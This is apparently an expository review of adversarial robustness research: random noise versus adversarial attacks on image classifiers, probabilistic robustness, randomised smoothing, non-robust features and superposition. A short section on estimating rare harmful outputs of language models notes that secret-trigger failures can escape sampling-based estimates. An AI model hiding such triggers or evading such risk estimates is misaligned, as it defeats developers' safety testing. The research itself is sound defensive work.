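| 2 times | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | not computed |
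| 5 times | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% | not computed |
| 10 times | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% | 2.5% and 1.4% |

The percentages are shares of the test images on which the attack could fool the network, and for the first three datasets they are medians over several pairs of classes. At 10 times the length, at least one of 2,000 random changes succeeded on about two in five CIFAR-10 images, so the networks' stability under random changes has limits. But one success in 2,000 is still rare, and on most ImageNet images none of the random changes succeeded.

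Both papers' results are consistent with a flat boundary because they concern noise of different lengths. In 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives the following error rates.

| Length of the noise relative to the distance to the boundary | Error rate | Noisy copies per error, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | about $10^{-28}$ | about $10^{28}$ |
| 10 times | about $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | 67 million |
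| 24 times | 1% | 100 |
| 55 times | 16% | 6 |

Ford and colleagues chose the noise so that 1% of copies failed, which takes noise about 24 times as long as the adversarial change. Sutton and colleagues stopped at 10 times. The error rate rises by a factor of more than half a million between the two. Their own theorem for a flat boundary at distance $\epsilon$, with random changes drawn evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$, limits the chance of crossing to

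$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2},$$

which falls exponentially with the dimension. For $\delta = 10\epsilon$ and $n = 3{,}072$, it is about 1 in 10 million.

However, a flat boundary at the measured distance cannot account for all the results. With such a boundary, at least one of 2,000 random changes of 10 times the length would succeed on only about 3 images in 100,000, but the observed rate was 41%. A likely reason is that the attack tried only one direction per image, so it could overestimate the distance to the nearest error but not underestimate it. If the boundary were typically at about 0.6 times the measured distance, the formula would give roughly the observed rate.

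The table also shows why sampling can miss errors close to the image. If a network classifies all of 2,000 noisy copies correctly, the rule of three puts its error rate in that noise below 0.15% at 95% confidence, so a flat boundary must be at least $3.0\,\sigma$ away. That is only 5% of the typical length of the noise on a CIFAR-10 image. With a million times as many copies and still no errors, this minimum distance rises to just $5.9\,\sigma$. If the boundary isn't flat, finding no errors in noise guarantees no minimum distance, because a thin region of errors can reach almost up to the image and have almost no probability.

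Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which random changes do cause errors. Two classes fill the two halves of a ball, with no gap between them. When the dimension $n$ is high, nearly all points in each half lie within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of the flat face. A random change of fixed length moves a point towards the face by an amount of the same order, so the chance of crossing doesn't vanish as $n$ grows. If a gap of fixed width separates the halves, the distance to the boundary no longer shrinks with $n$ but the random movement towards it does, so random changes practically never cause errors in high dimensions. A margin between the classes therefore protects against random changes but leaves the points vulnerable to an adversary who knows which direction to move them.

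### Probabilistic robustness

Some researchers take the share of random changes that a network withstands as a measure of robustness in its own right. The probabilistic robustness of a classifier $f$ at an input $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\gamma) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

where $\delta$ comes from a chosen distribution over changes of size at most $\gamma$. Robust error counts an input as a failure if a single allowed change succeeds, however improbable. Probabilistic robustness measures how improbable it is.

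Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PRBench* that many applications only need to keep the risk of a wrong answer below an acceptable level. Webb and colleagues gave the first formal definition in 2019 and also proposed a way to estimate very small failure probabilities. Their method, multi-level splitting, replaces one rare event with a chain of less rare ones. It first estimates how often noise brings the network's margin below some moderate level, then how often the margin falls below a lower level given that it is already below the first, and so on until it reaches zero. If each of ten steps has a probability of one in ten, the failure probability is $10^{-10}$, yet each step needs only a modest sample.

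In 2022, Robey and colleagues proposed measuring the share of inputs that withstand at least a fraction $1-\rho$ of random changes, where the user sets $\rho$. They also proposed training on the average loss over the worst few per cent of random changes, known in finance as conditional value at risk. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents this work as a way to balance average and worst-case performance.

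PRBench compares 13 training methods across 229 networks, seven datasets and ten architectures. Its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show how far robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial attacks can diverge.

| Training | Accuracy | Robustness to uniform noise up to 0.03 | Robustness to uniform noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
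| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| On the worst random draws | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

At a noise limit of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the ordinary network's prediction stays correct under nearly 98% of random changes. For about 90% of the images it classifies correctly, the prediction stays correct under at least 99% of them. Yet AutoAttack makes the network misclassify every image. The noise columns exclude images that the network misclassifies without noise, which makes the less accurate networks look slightly better.

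Adversarial training gave more probabilistic robustness than the methods that train on random changes, but its accuracy was 11 points lower. A hybrid method, which uses attacks to look for large regions of errors, did slightly better, with 95.46% at the larger noise limit, but each pass through the data took about five times as long. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest in PRBench that separate training for random changes may have little practical use. They also report smaller generalisation gaps for the methods that train on random changes, and explain this with a bound based on how smoothly the training loss varies with the weights. They report a gap of 11.4 points for the adversarially trained network at 0.03. But its test value is 99.63%, and the training value can be at most 0.37 points higher, so the reported gap must also count images that the network gets wrong without noise. Much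 of it may therefore be the ordinary generalisation gap.

### An adversary does not sample at random

Average error under random noise is of little use as a measure against an attacker who can choose the input, as the ordinary network in PRBench shows. Researchers who use the measure mostly accept this. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a complement to worst-case measures, meant for sensor noise and for unsophisticated attackers who try random changes. That is reasonable for a camera in bad light, but it doesn't cover an attacker with access to gradients. Even an attacker who can only guess may find errors that occur once in a million tries, if they can make enough guesses.

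Measuring robustness this way also requires choosing a distribution of changes, and the choice matters even when no adversary is involved. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise and adversarial training both made networks less accurate on foggy and low-contrast images. Under the most severe contrast change, an adversarially trained network was about 55% accurate, compared with about 85% for an ordinary one.

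Wang and colleagues therefore replace the fixed distribution with the most damaging one in an allowed family. The resulting value is no higher than the probabilistic robustness under any distribution in the family, and no lower than the worst-case robustness. It equals the worst-case robustness if the family contains every distribution, because a distribution can then put all its weight on the single worst change. How close the measure comes to worst-case robustness therefore depends on the family.

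In practice, the learned distribution of image changes is a mixture of Gaussians whose weights, means and spreads come from a small network. This network learns to fool the classifier on training images, and changes are then drawn from the mixture for test images. With changes of up to 16/255, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 withstood 97.21% of changes drawn uniformly, 76.29% of those drawn from the learned distribution and none of the attacks in AutoAttack.

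Wang and colleagues call the estimate conservative, which is true only in comparison with fixed noise. Training may miss the most damaging distribution, making the estimate too optimistic, and their results suggest that this happened. With seven Gaussians, a mixture that could depend only on the label lowered the estimate to 64.88%. A mixture that could also depend on the image should do at least as much damage, but it lowered the estimate only to 76.27%.

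### Training for the average

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness and derive a training method from it. They state the bound in terms of the divergence between two distributions, one concentrated near the original image and one concentrated where the loss is high. Written out, it comes down to Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large if its average is small. Whenever the network errs, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss is at least $\ln 2$. Hence

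$$\mathrm{PR} \ge 1 - \frac{\text{average loss under noise}}{\ln 2}.$$

An average loss of 0.1 guarantees a probabilistic robustness of at least 86%.

Following the bound literally would mean training on random noise, which did worse than adversarial training in PRBench. The practical method instead combines gradient steps with random noise to search for harmful changes, then gives slightly less weight to the examples with the highest loss. Compared with PGD training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it raised probabilistic robustness at the largest noise scale tested, 0.2, from 77.03% to 80.62%, but lowered accuracy under a PGD attack from 45.80% to 32.53%.

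Without the weighting, the method already reached 79.81%, so most of the improvement on this network came from how it searches for changes. With the paper's example setting, two examples with losses of 0.5 and 5 would differ in weight by less than half a per cent. The weighting seemed to matter more on CIFAR-100 with a larger network, where it raised the value from 63.98% to 67.12%. Compared with PGD training, the full method gained 8.1 points of probabilistic robustness on that network and lost 6.8 points of accuracy under attack. This is a better trade-off than on CIFAR-10, but a designer still has to decide which of the two the application needs.

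### Estimating very rare failures of language models

The same estimation problem arises for language models, with text in place of noisy images. A developer may want to know how often a model will produce some unacceptable output when this happens far too rarely to show up in a test.

Wu and Hilton studied a small version of this in 2024. They estimated how often transformer language models with at most four layers would give a particular token as their top prediction, over a formal distribution of input texts. The true probabilities were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method was allowed 65,536 model runs, which would usually include no example of the token being the top prediction. To check the estimates, Wu and Hilton ran the models on about 4 billion random inputs.

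One family of methods they tested, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ that makes the event common, and corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_p[\text{event}] = \mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\mathbf 1\{\text{event}\}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

If an input is a thousand times as likely under $q$ as under the original distribution $p$, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/1000. Methods in the other family run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a simple distribution to its outputs or internal activations, and extrapolate to the tail. For example, if the gap between two scores looks normal with a mean six standard deviations above zero, the chance that it falls below zero is about $10^{-9}$. The noise-distance formula uses the same kind of extrapolation, which is exact for a flat boundary and a guess elsewhere.

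Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the failure. If a model fails only on inputs that no search can find, such as a text containing a secret trigger, the estimate will be too low. Wu and Hilton hope that extrapolation can eventually cover such cases. They also point out that training a model to minimise the estimated probability of a bad output would generalise adversarial training, which can only correct failures that an attack has found.

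In 2025, Jones and colleagues studied how risk grows as more people use a model. A language model samples its answers, so each query has its own probability $p$ of producing a harmful one. They measured $p$ for a modest set of queries and used extreme value theory to forecast the largest value in a much bigger set. In the upper tail, they found that $-\ln(-\ln p)$ was nearly linear in the logarithm of the share of queries with a probability above $p$, so $-\ln p$ for the worst query shrinks by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

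Suppose that $-\ln p$ for the worst query is 10 among 100 queries and 8 among 1,000. If each further tenfold increase in queries also multiplies it by 0.8, the worst of a million queries should have $-\ln p \approx 4.1$. Its probability of a harmful answer would be about 1.7%, compared with 0.005% for the worst of the first hundred. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on query volumes up to three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation set, and found that they could predict the emergence of several kinds of harmful behaviour.

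The forecast assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Users who search for failures break that assumption, as does an adversary who chooses a perturbation instead of drawing one at random.

### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also produce a guarantee against every change up to a given length, if one is willing to alter the classifier. Randomised smoothing replaces a network $f$ with a vote. To classify an image $x$, one adds Gaussian noise to many copies, runs $f$ on each and outputs the most common answer:

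$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big], \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the top class has a probability of at least $p > \tfrac12$ under the noise, the smoothed classifier $g$ gives the same answer for every change to $x$ shorter than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius is 1.16.

To see why, suppose that an adversary moves the image by a distance $r$, and ask which network $f$ would lose the most votes. A standard result from hypothesis testing, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, gives the answer: one with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. If the top class of such a network has probability $p$, the image lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the boundary, on the right side of it. The move shortens that distance by $r$, so the share of votes for the class falls to

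$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Every other network loses fewer votes, so the radius holds for all of them. In terms of Lipschitz constants, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, regarded as a function of the image, never changes faster than the image moves, however steep the network itself may be.

This is the noise-distance formula again, with $p = 1-\mu$, but now applied to the smoothed classifier. If the original network errs on 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.5$, the median distance from a noisy copy to one of the network's errors is at most 1.16. For the smoothed classifier, no change to the clean image smaller than 1.16 can alter the answer. Both can hold because the original network may have an error 0.01 away from the clean image, while the majority vote over noisy copies still gives the right answer there.

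### Sampling, cost and certified accuracy

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower limit on that class's probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains. Even if the network puts every copy in the same class, the number of copies limits the radius.

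| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2.5\,\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | $3.8\,\sigma$ |
| 10 million | $4.8\,\sigma$ |

Sutton and colleagues criticise methods of this kind because the number of random samples needed to find one adversarial example grows exponentially with the dimension. That is a good objection to using noise to find the original network's errors, but smoothing only has to establish that one class has a clear majority, and the number of samples this takes does not depend on the dimension. The guarantee covers only the majority vote, not the original network, and the vote takes a lot of computation to run.

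Certified radii also make it possible to measure robustness on an ordinary test set. The certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Subtracting it from 100% gives an upper limit on the robust error for those images, apart from the small chance that a certificate is wrong. Attacks give only a lower limit. Because the test images are fresh draws, the usual held-out guarantee extends the upper limit to the whole data distribution.

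On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. They trained the network on noisy images, because with an ordinary network the correct class loses the vote once the noise is strong. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised the figure to 71% without any further training, by placing a pretrained denoiser from an image-generating diffusion model in front of a pretrained classifier.

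These radii are small compared with the images. An ImageNet image with 150,528 colour values and a typical value of 0.5 has a length of about 194, so a radius of 0.5 is less than 0.3% of the image's length. A larger $\sigma$ increases the possible radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ is about as long as the image.

### The limits of Gaussian noise in other norms

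Gaussian noise suits the $\ell_2$ norm because it spreads equally in all directions. Most robust accuracies reported for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use the $\ell_\infty$ norm instead, and changing each of $d$ colour values by $\epsilon$ produces a change with an $\ell_2$ length of $\epsilon\sqrt d$. A certified radius of 1.16 on CIFAR-10 therefore covers $\ell_\infty$ changes of only about 5/255. Covering the usual 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, which means $\sigma = 0.75$ if the top class has a probability of 99%. On ImageNet, a limit of 4/255 corresponds to an $\ell_2$ length of 6.1. At the same probability, this would require $\sigma = 2.6$, more than twice the full range of a colour value.

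Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. In 2020, Blum and colleagues proved that any noise distribution that gives an $\ell_\infty$ guarantee of size $\epsilon$ for every possible network must, up to constants, add noise of size $\epsilon\sqrt d$ to nearly every colour value. Kumar and colleagues proved similar limits that year for a broad family of noise distributions. These results apply to guarantees that use only the votes. A method that also uses a property of the network, such as its Lipschitz constant, could in principle give stronger guarantees.

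### The average certified radius

Researchers often summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, counting the radius as zero for images it gets wrong. Sun and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is a poor measure, because a useless classifier can score arbitrarily high on it. For example, a network that always answers "cat" is right for a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images. It gives every noisy copy of an image the same label, so with 100,000 copies per image, each image it gets right has a certified radius of $3.8\,\sigma$. The average over the test set is $0.38\,\sigma$, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ increases.

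The average radius also gives too much weight to gains on images that are already certified. Raising the probability of the correct class from 99% to 99.9% adds $0.76\,\sigma$ to the radius of an already certified image. Raising it from 45% to 55% turns an uncertified image into a certified one but adds only $0.13\,\sigma$. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with a higher average radius did worse on hard images, and that they could reach state-of-the-art averages by discarding hard images during training. Certified accuracy at several fixed radii is harder to inflate this way, since each image counts at most once at each radius.

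## What the network learns: non-robust features, superposition and the bias of training

Error rates in noise, slopes and certified radii describe how a trained network behaves, but they don't explain why ordinary training so often produces a network that tiny changes to the input can fool. To explain this, several groups of researchers have studied which patterns networks use, how networks store them, and which network gradient descent reaches among the many that fit the data.

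### Useful patterns that an adversary can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are fragile because they rely on patterns that really do predict the label. With two classes, $y = \pm 1$, a feature is any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label,

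$$\mathbb E[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

and robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst allowed change to each input,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature is one whose correlation with the label is clearly positive on unaltered inputs but negative under attack.

A made-up example shows why a classifier would use such a feature. The first coordinate of each input is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the label $y$ 95% of the time. Each of the other 1,000 coordinates equals $0.1y$ plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. One of these coordinates alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but their average equals $0.1y$ with an error of about 0.03. An adversary who can change every coordinate by 0.2 can move the average to about $-0.1y$, but can't change the sign of the first coordinate.

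| Rule | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the first coordinate | 5% | 5% |
| Sign of the average of the others | 0.08% | 99.9% |

Training for accuracy favours the average because it has the lower test error. The average also works as well on new inputs as on training examples, so there is no generalisation gap for a bound to measure. If image networks rely on such features, the same patterns produce both good generalisation and vulnerability, so good generalisation is no evidence against vulnerability.

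### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which almost nothing else could teach the right answer:

1. They trained an ordinary network on a standard dataset such as CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they chose a target class. In one version the target was random. In the other it depended on the true class, so that all images of one class got the same wrong target.
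3. They altered each image very slightly so that the network output the target class.
4. They labelled the altered image with the target class.
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on the original, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set is simply mislabelled. The new networks still did well on the test images.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, a restricted version of ImageNet |
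|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result for fixed targets is the strongest evidence. Suppose every cat in the training set is labelled "dog". A network that learned from the visible cats would label every test cat a dog, and would score 0% if it did the same for all ten classes. Guessing would give 10%. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned must also occur in real dogs. If these networks had scored no better than guessing, that would have refuted the account for CIFAR-10. Memorised noise of the kind in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example couldn't have produced the result, since it is useless on fresh inputs.

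The account would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. On this view, non-robust features are in the data, so different networks learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. Attacks designed for the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images.

The account also predicts that ordinary training will produce a robust network once the non-robust features are removed from the data. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them using an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until its activations in that network's last hidden layer nearly matched those of the training image, then gave it the training image's label. Only the features that the robust network uses should then predict the label. Ordinary training on the altered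 images gave good accuracy both with and without an attack.

This second result is weaker than it first looked. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and found a robust accuracy of 2.0% against changes of up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remained in the altered images. That may be right, but the prediction becomes very hard to test if one can blame any remaining fragility on incomplete removal of these features.

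### A mismatch between two distances

Ilyas and colleagues also solve exactly a case in which the two classes are Gaussians with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier outputs the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which gives a large weight to directions in which the data vary little. The classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations of the data, while the adversary's limit is in ordinary length, so a short step in a low-variance direction can be many standard deviations long.

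For a small limit on the adversary, training on attacked inputs finds the same means but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the allowed change. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, variances of 1 and 0.01 become about 1.19 and 0.14. If the means differ equally in both directions, the second direction originally gets 100 times the weight of the first, and after robust training only about 9 times. The classifier gives up some accuracy because it now makes less use of a reliable clue. Ilyas and colleagues add that the conflict isn't inevitable, and describe a similar task for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training finds a fragile one.

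### Leaks, mixtures and bugs

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with responses. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that a network can also learn some robust features from the random-target images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain how this can happen in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Suppose a robust feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but the attack then shifts it by, say, 0.1 towards the new label, and a network can learn from that shift. This doesn't work with fixed targets, because the feature is still 0.9 for a cat labelled "dog", which is the wrong sign for the new label.

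Goh measured the leak with a linear classifier that could use only ten features with guaranteed robustness. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images was 23.5% after training on the random-target set and 6.81%, which is below chance, after training on the fixed-target set. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure is for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak could account for more than a third of it, though this correction does not affect the fixed-target result.

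*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), a second comment, concerns the definition of such features. Goh mixes a robust, useful feature with one that is fragile and useless. The mixture correlates with the label, and an adversary can reverse that correlation by changing the useless part, so the mixture meets the definition even though neither part is both useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues accept this, but point out that such mixtures could not have produced the fixed-target result. The attack would have changed only the useless part, and the network would have learned to associate the useful part with the wrong class. Goh agrees that the experiment rules out such mixtures and calls a better definition an open problem.

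In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and this network too generalised to the original test set. He regards the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from errors. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the incorrect labels also carry information about features. If an imperfect network labels images with a green background as frogs, a new network trained on those labels learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs.

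The most serious challenge comes from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He searched for image changes of at most 8/255 per colour value that fool one network while ten others, trained the same way from different random starts, keep giving the right answer. He then used the changed images in the fixed-target experiment.

| | Ordinary PGD attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
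| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the altered images: accuracy on the true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network: accuracy if each class is replaced by its target | 40.4% | 75.9% |

From Nakkiran's images, the new network learned to call cats dogs, as a person would. The alterations contained almost nothing that helps with real images, yet they fooled the attacked network nearly every time. Even with the ordinary attack, the new network learned more from the visible content than from the alterations. When the alterations were limited by Euclidean length, however, it learned more from them than from the visible content (33.2% against 27.3%), so the result depends on the attack.

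Engstrom and colleagues answer that fixing a network's bugs won't be enough to make it robust as long as some adversarial examples come from useful features. They say they never claimed that all of them do. They also note that Nakkiran's images didn't transfer to other networks, and that networks trained on those images didn't learn to classify ordinary ones, as their account of transfer predicts.

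How often attacks exploit quirks of one network, rather than features shared across networks, depends on the size of the change to the image. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network and measured how much the copies' average output changed between the original image and the altered one. They divided this by the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had changed class, and a value near 0 means the attack exploits a quirk of one network. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, a sizeable share of the weakest successful attacks exploited quirks, while stronger attacks mostly used shared features. Adversarial training protected against attacks on quirks and raised the change needed to exploit shared features to about 32/255.

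The measure is based on the assumption that whatever several copies have in common comes from the data, so it can't independently confirm that features explain transfer. A different test by Crawford and colleagues gives that explanation some support. They slightly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images. Images from an ordinary attack kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time, while images built not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time and mostly returned to the right label.

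### More features than dimensions

Non-robust features are a property of the data and the threat model. Another account traces the fragility to the way a network stores its features. It starts from the assumption that a layer represents each feature $i$ as a direction $v_i$, so that its activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles. This is called superposition. Reading off feature $j$ then gives

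$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

for directions of length 1, and the sum on the right is interference from the other features.

Suppose that 100 directions are spread as evenly as possible in 20 dimensions. Two of them typically overlap by about 0.2. If only one other feature is active, the error in the reading of feature $j$ is small and a threshold can remove it. But an adversary can change all 99 other features at once, choosing the sign of each change so that they all push the reading in the same direction. A change of total length $\delta$ then moves the reading by up to $2\delta$, twice as far as the same change applied to feature $j$ itself. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that such interference might cause adversarial examples.

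Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each feature is active less often. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was active from 100% to 10% of inputs, and attacked them with changes of 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability rose with the number of stored features per hidden unit, except for a dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training of the same toy networks lowered the number of features per unit and roughly halved the average interference.

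No one can directly set the amount of superposition in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ImageNet networks with four levels of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions out of a large learned collection, which should be harder when more features share the space. The autoencoders reconstructed activations better in more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but activations that vary in fewer ways would also be easier to rebuild. At most, the result shows that robustness affects superposition in real networks, not that superposition makes them fragile.

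Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that adversarial training removes non-robust features, and that superposition falls because fewer features are left to store. He used the same toy network but split the 100 features into 30 strong ones, scaled by 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2, which stand for non-robust features. At all four levels of sparsity he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, the ordinary network kept all 100. Elimadi presents this as an explanation of Gorton and Lewis's finding, but it also means that the fall in superposition may be a by-product and need not be what makes the network robust.

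The set-up makes the outcome likely, though. An allowed change has a length of roughly 1, and a weak feature is never larger than 0.2, so the adversary can overwrite any weak feature completely. Ignoring weak features barely increases the network's reconstruction error. Elimadi also restricted the main comparison to sparsity levels at which adversarial training makes the network drop more features. In a real network, no one knows in advance which features are weak.

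### Do attacks follow the interference?

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predict which changes an attack will make. In their toy task, each class has its own group of input values and the correct label is the class with the largest total. One can therefore recompute the correct label after any change. A linear network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. If $W_e$ is the compression and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions along which the network reads classes $j$ and $k$, the best way to push an input from class $j$ towards class $k$ is a change proportional to

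$$W_e^\top(w_k - w_j).$$

The changes that PGD found closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A close match is to be expected, because PGD follows gradients and the formula is the gradient of the score difference, which is the same everywhere in a linear network.

Their results on transfer are more informative. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated so strongly that every network arrived at the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

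Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the pixel change pushed each class score and how far each class direction overlapped with the direction from the true class to the target. They compared the two measurements across all classes except the true and target classes, since including those would inflate the correlation.

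| Dimensions of the narrow layer (CIFAR-10) | Test accuracy | Correlation between the profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

The match is close only in networks that are too narrow to be accurate. Part of it also follows from algebra, because to first order an attack changes a class score by the overlap between that class's direction and the movement the attack causes in the narrow layer. The toy theory predicts no adversarial examples when ten classes have ten dimensions, but attacks on the transformers still succeeded in that case. Superposition in earlier layers may be responsible, but testing this would require a way to find the features there.

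A network with no narrow layer can also use few dimensions. When the penalty on large weights rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This matters in practice because such penalties are a standard way to reduce overfitting. But the correlation describes the shape of an attack, so a higher correlation does not by itself mean that smaller changes to the input can fool the network.

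Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The linear classifier for 3s and 7s that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked supports the claim that it is not necessary, since that classifier has no hidden layer in which features could share dimensions. Gorton and Lewis make the stronger suggestion that superposition may be the primary cause. That would be hard to defend if someone reduced superposition in an image network without removing any features and the network stayed just as vulnerable.

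### The dimension of a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at everything a network would accept as a member of a class, including images that no camera would ever take. They define the perceptual manifold of a class $c$ as the set of images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c\mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

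To sample from it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient of the class probability until it passes 0.9. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ are the variances along the principal axes of the samples, the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals $k$ if the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others. If one direction has variance 100 and 100 others each have variance 1, the ratio is only about 4, because the single high-variance direction dominates.

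The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. For CLIP, a network that matches images to text, it was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528 at full resolution, whether the text described a bedroom or was gibberish. Most of the sampled images look like noise.

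Salvatore and colleagues argue that a class which spreads over nearly all of image space must come close to every image, whatever the image shows. They predicted that robust networks would have classes of lower dimension, and robustness and class dimension were clearly negatively correlated across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. A network with 43% robust accuracy had class dimensions between about 1,400 and 3,000. The average for the most robust networks was about 250, still 25 times the value for photographs. In one of these, with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions were recognisable to a person as deer, dogs and horses.

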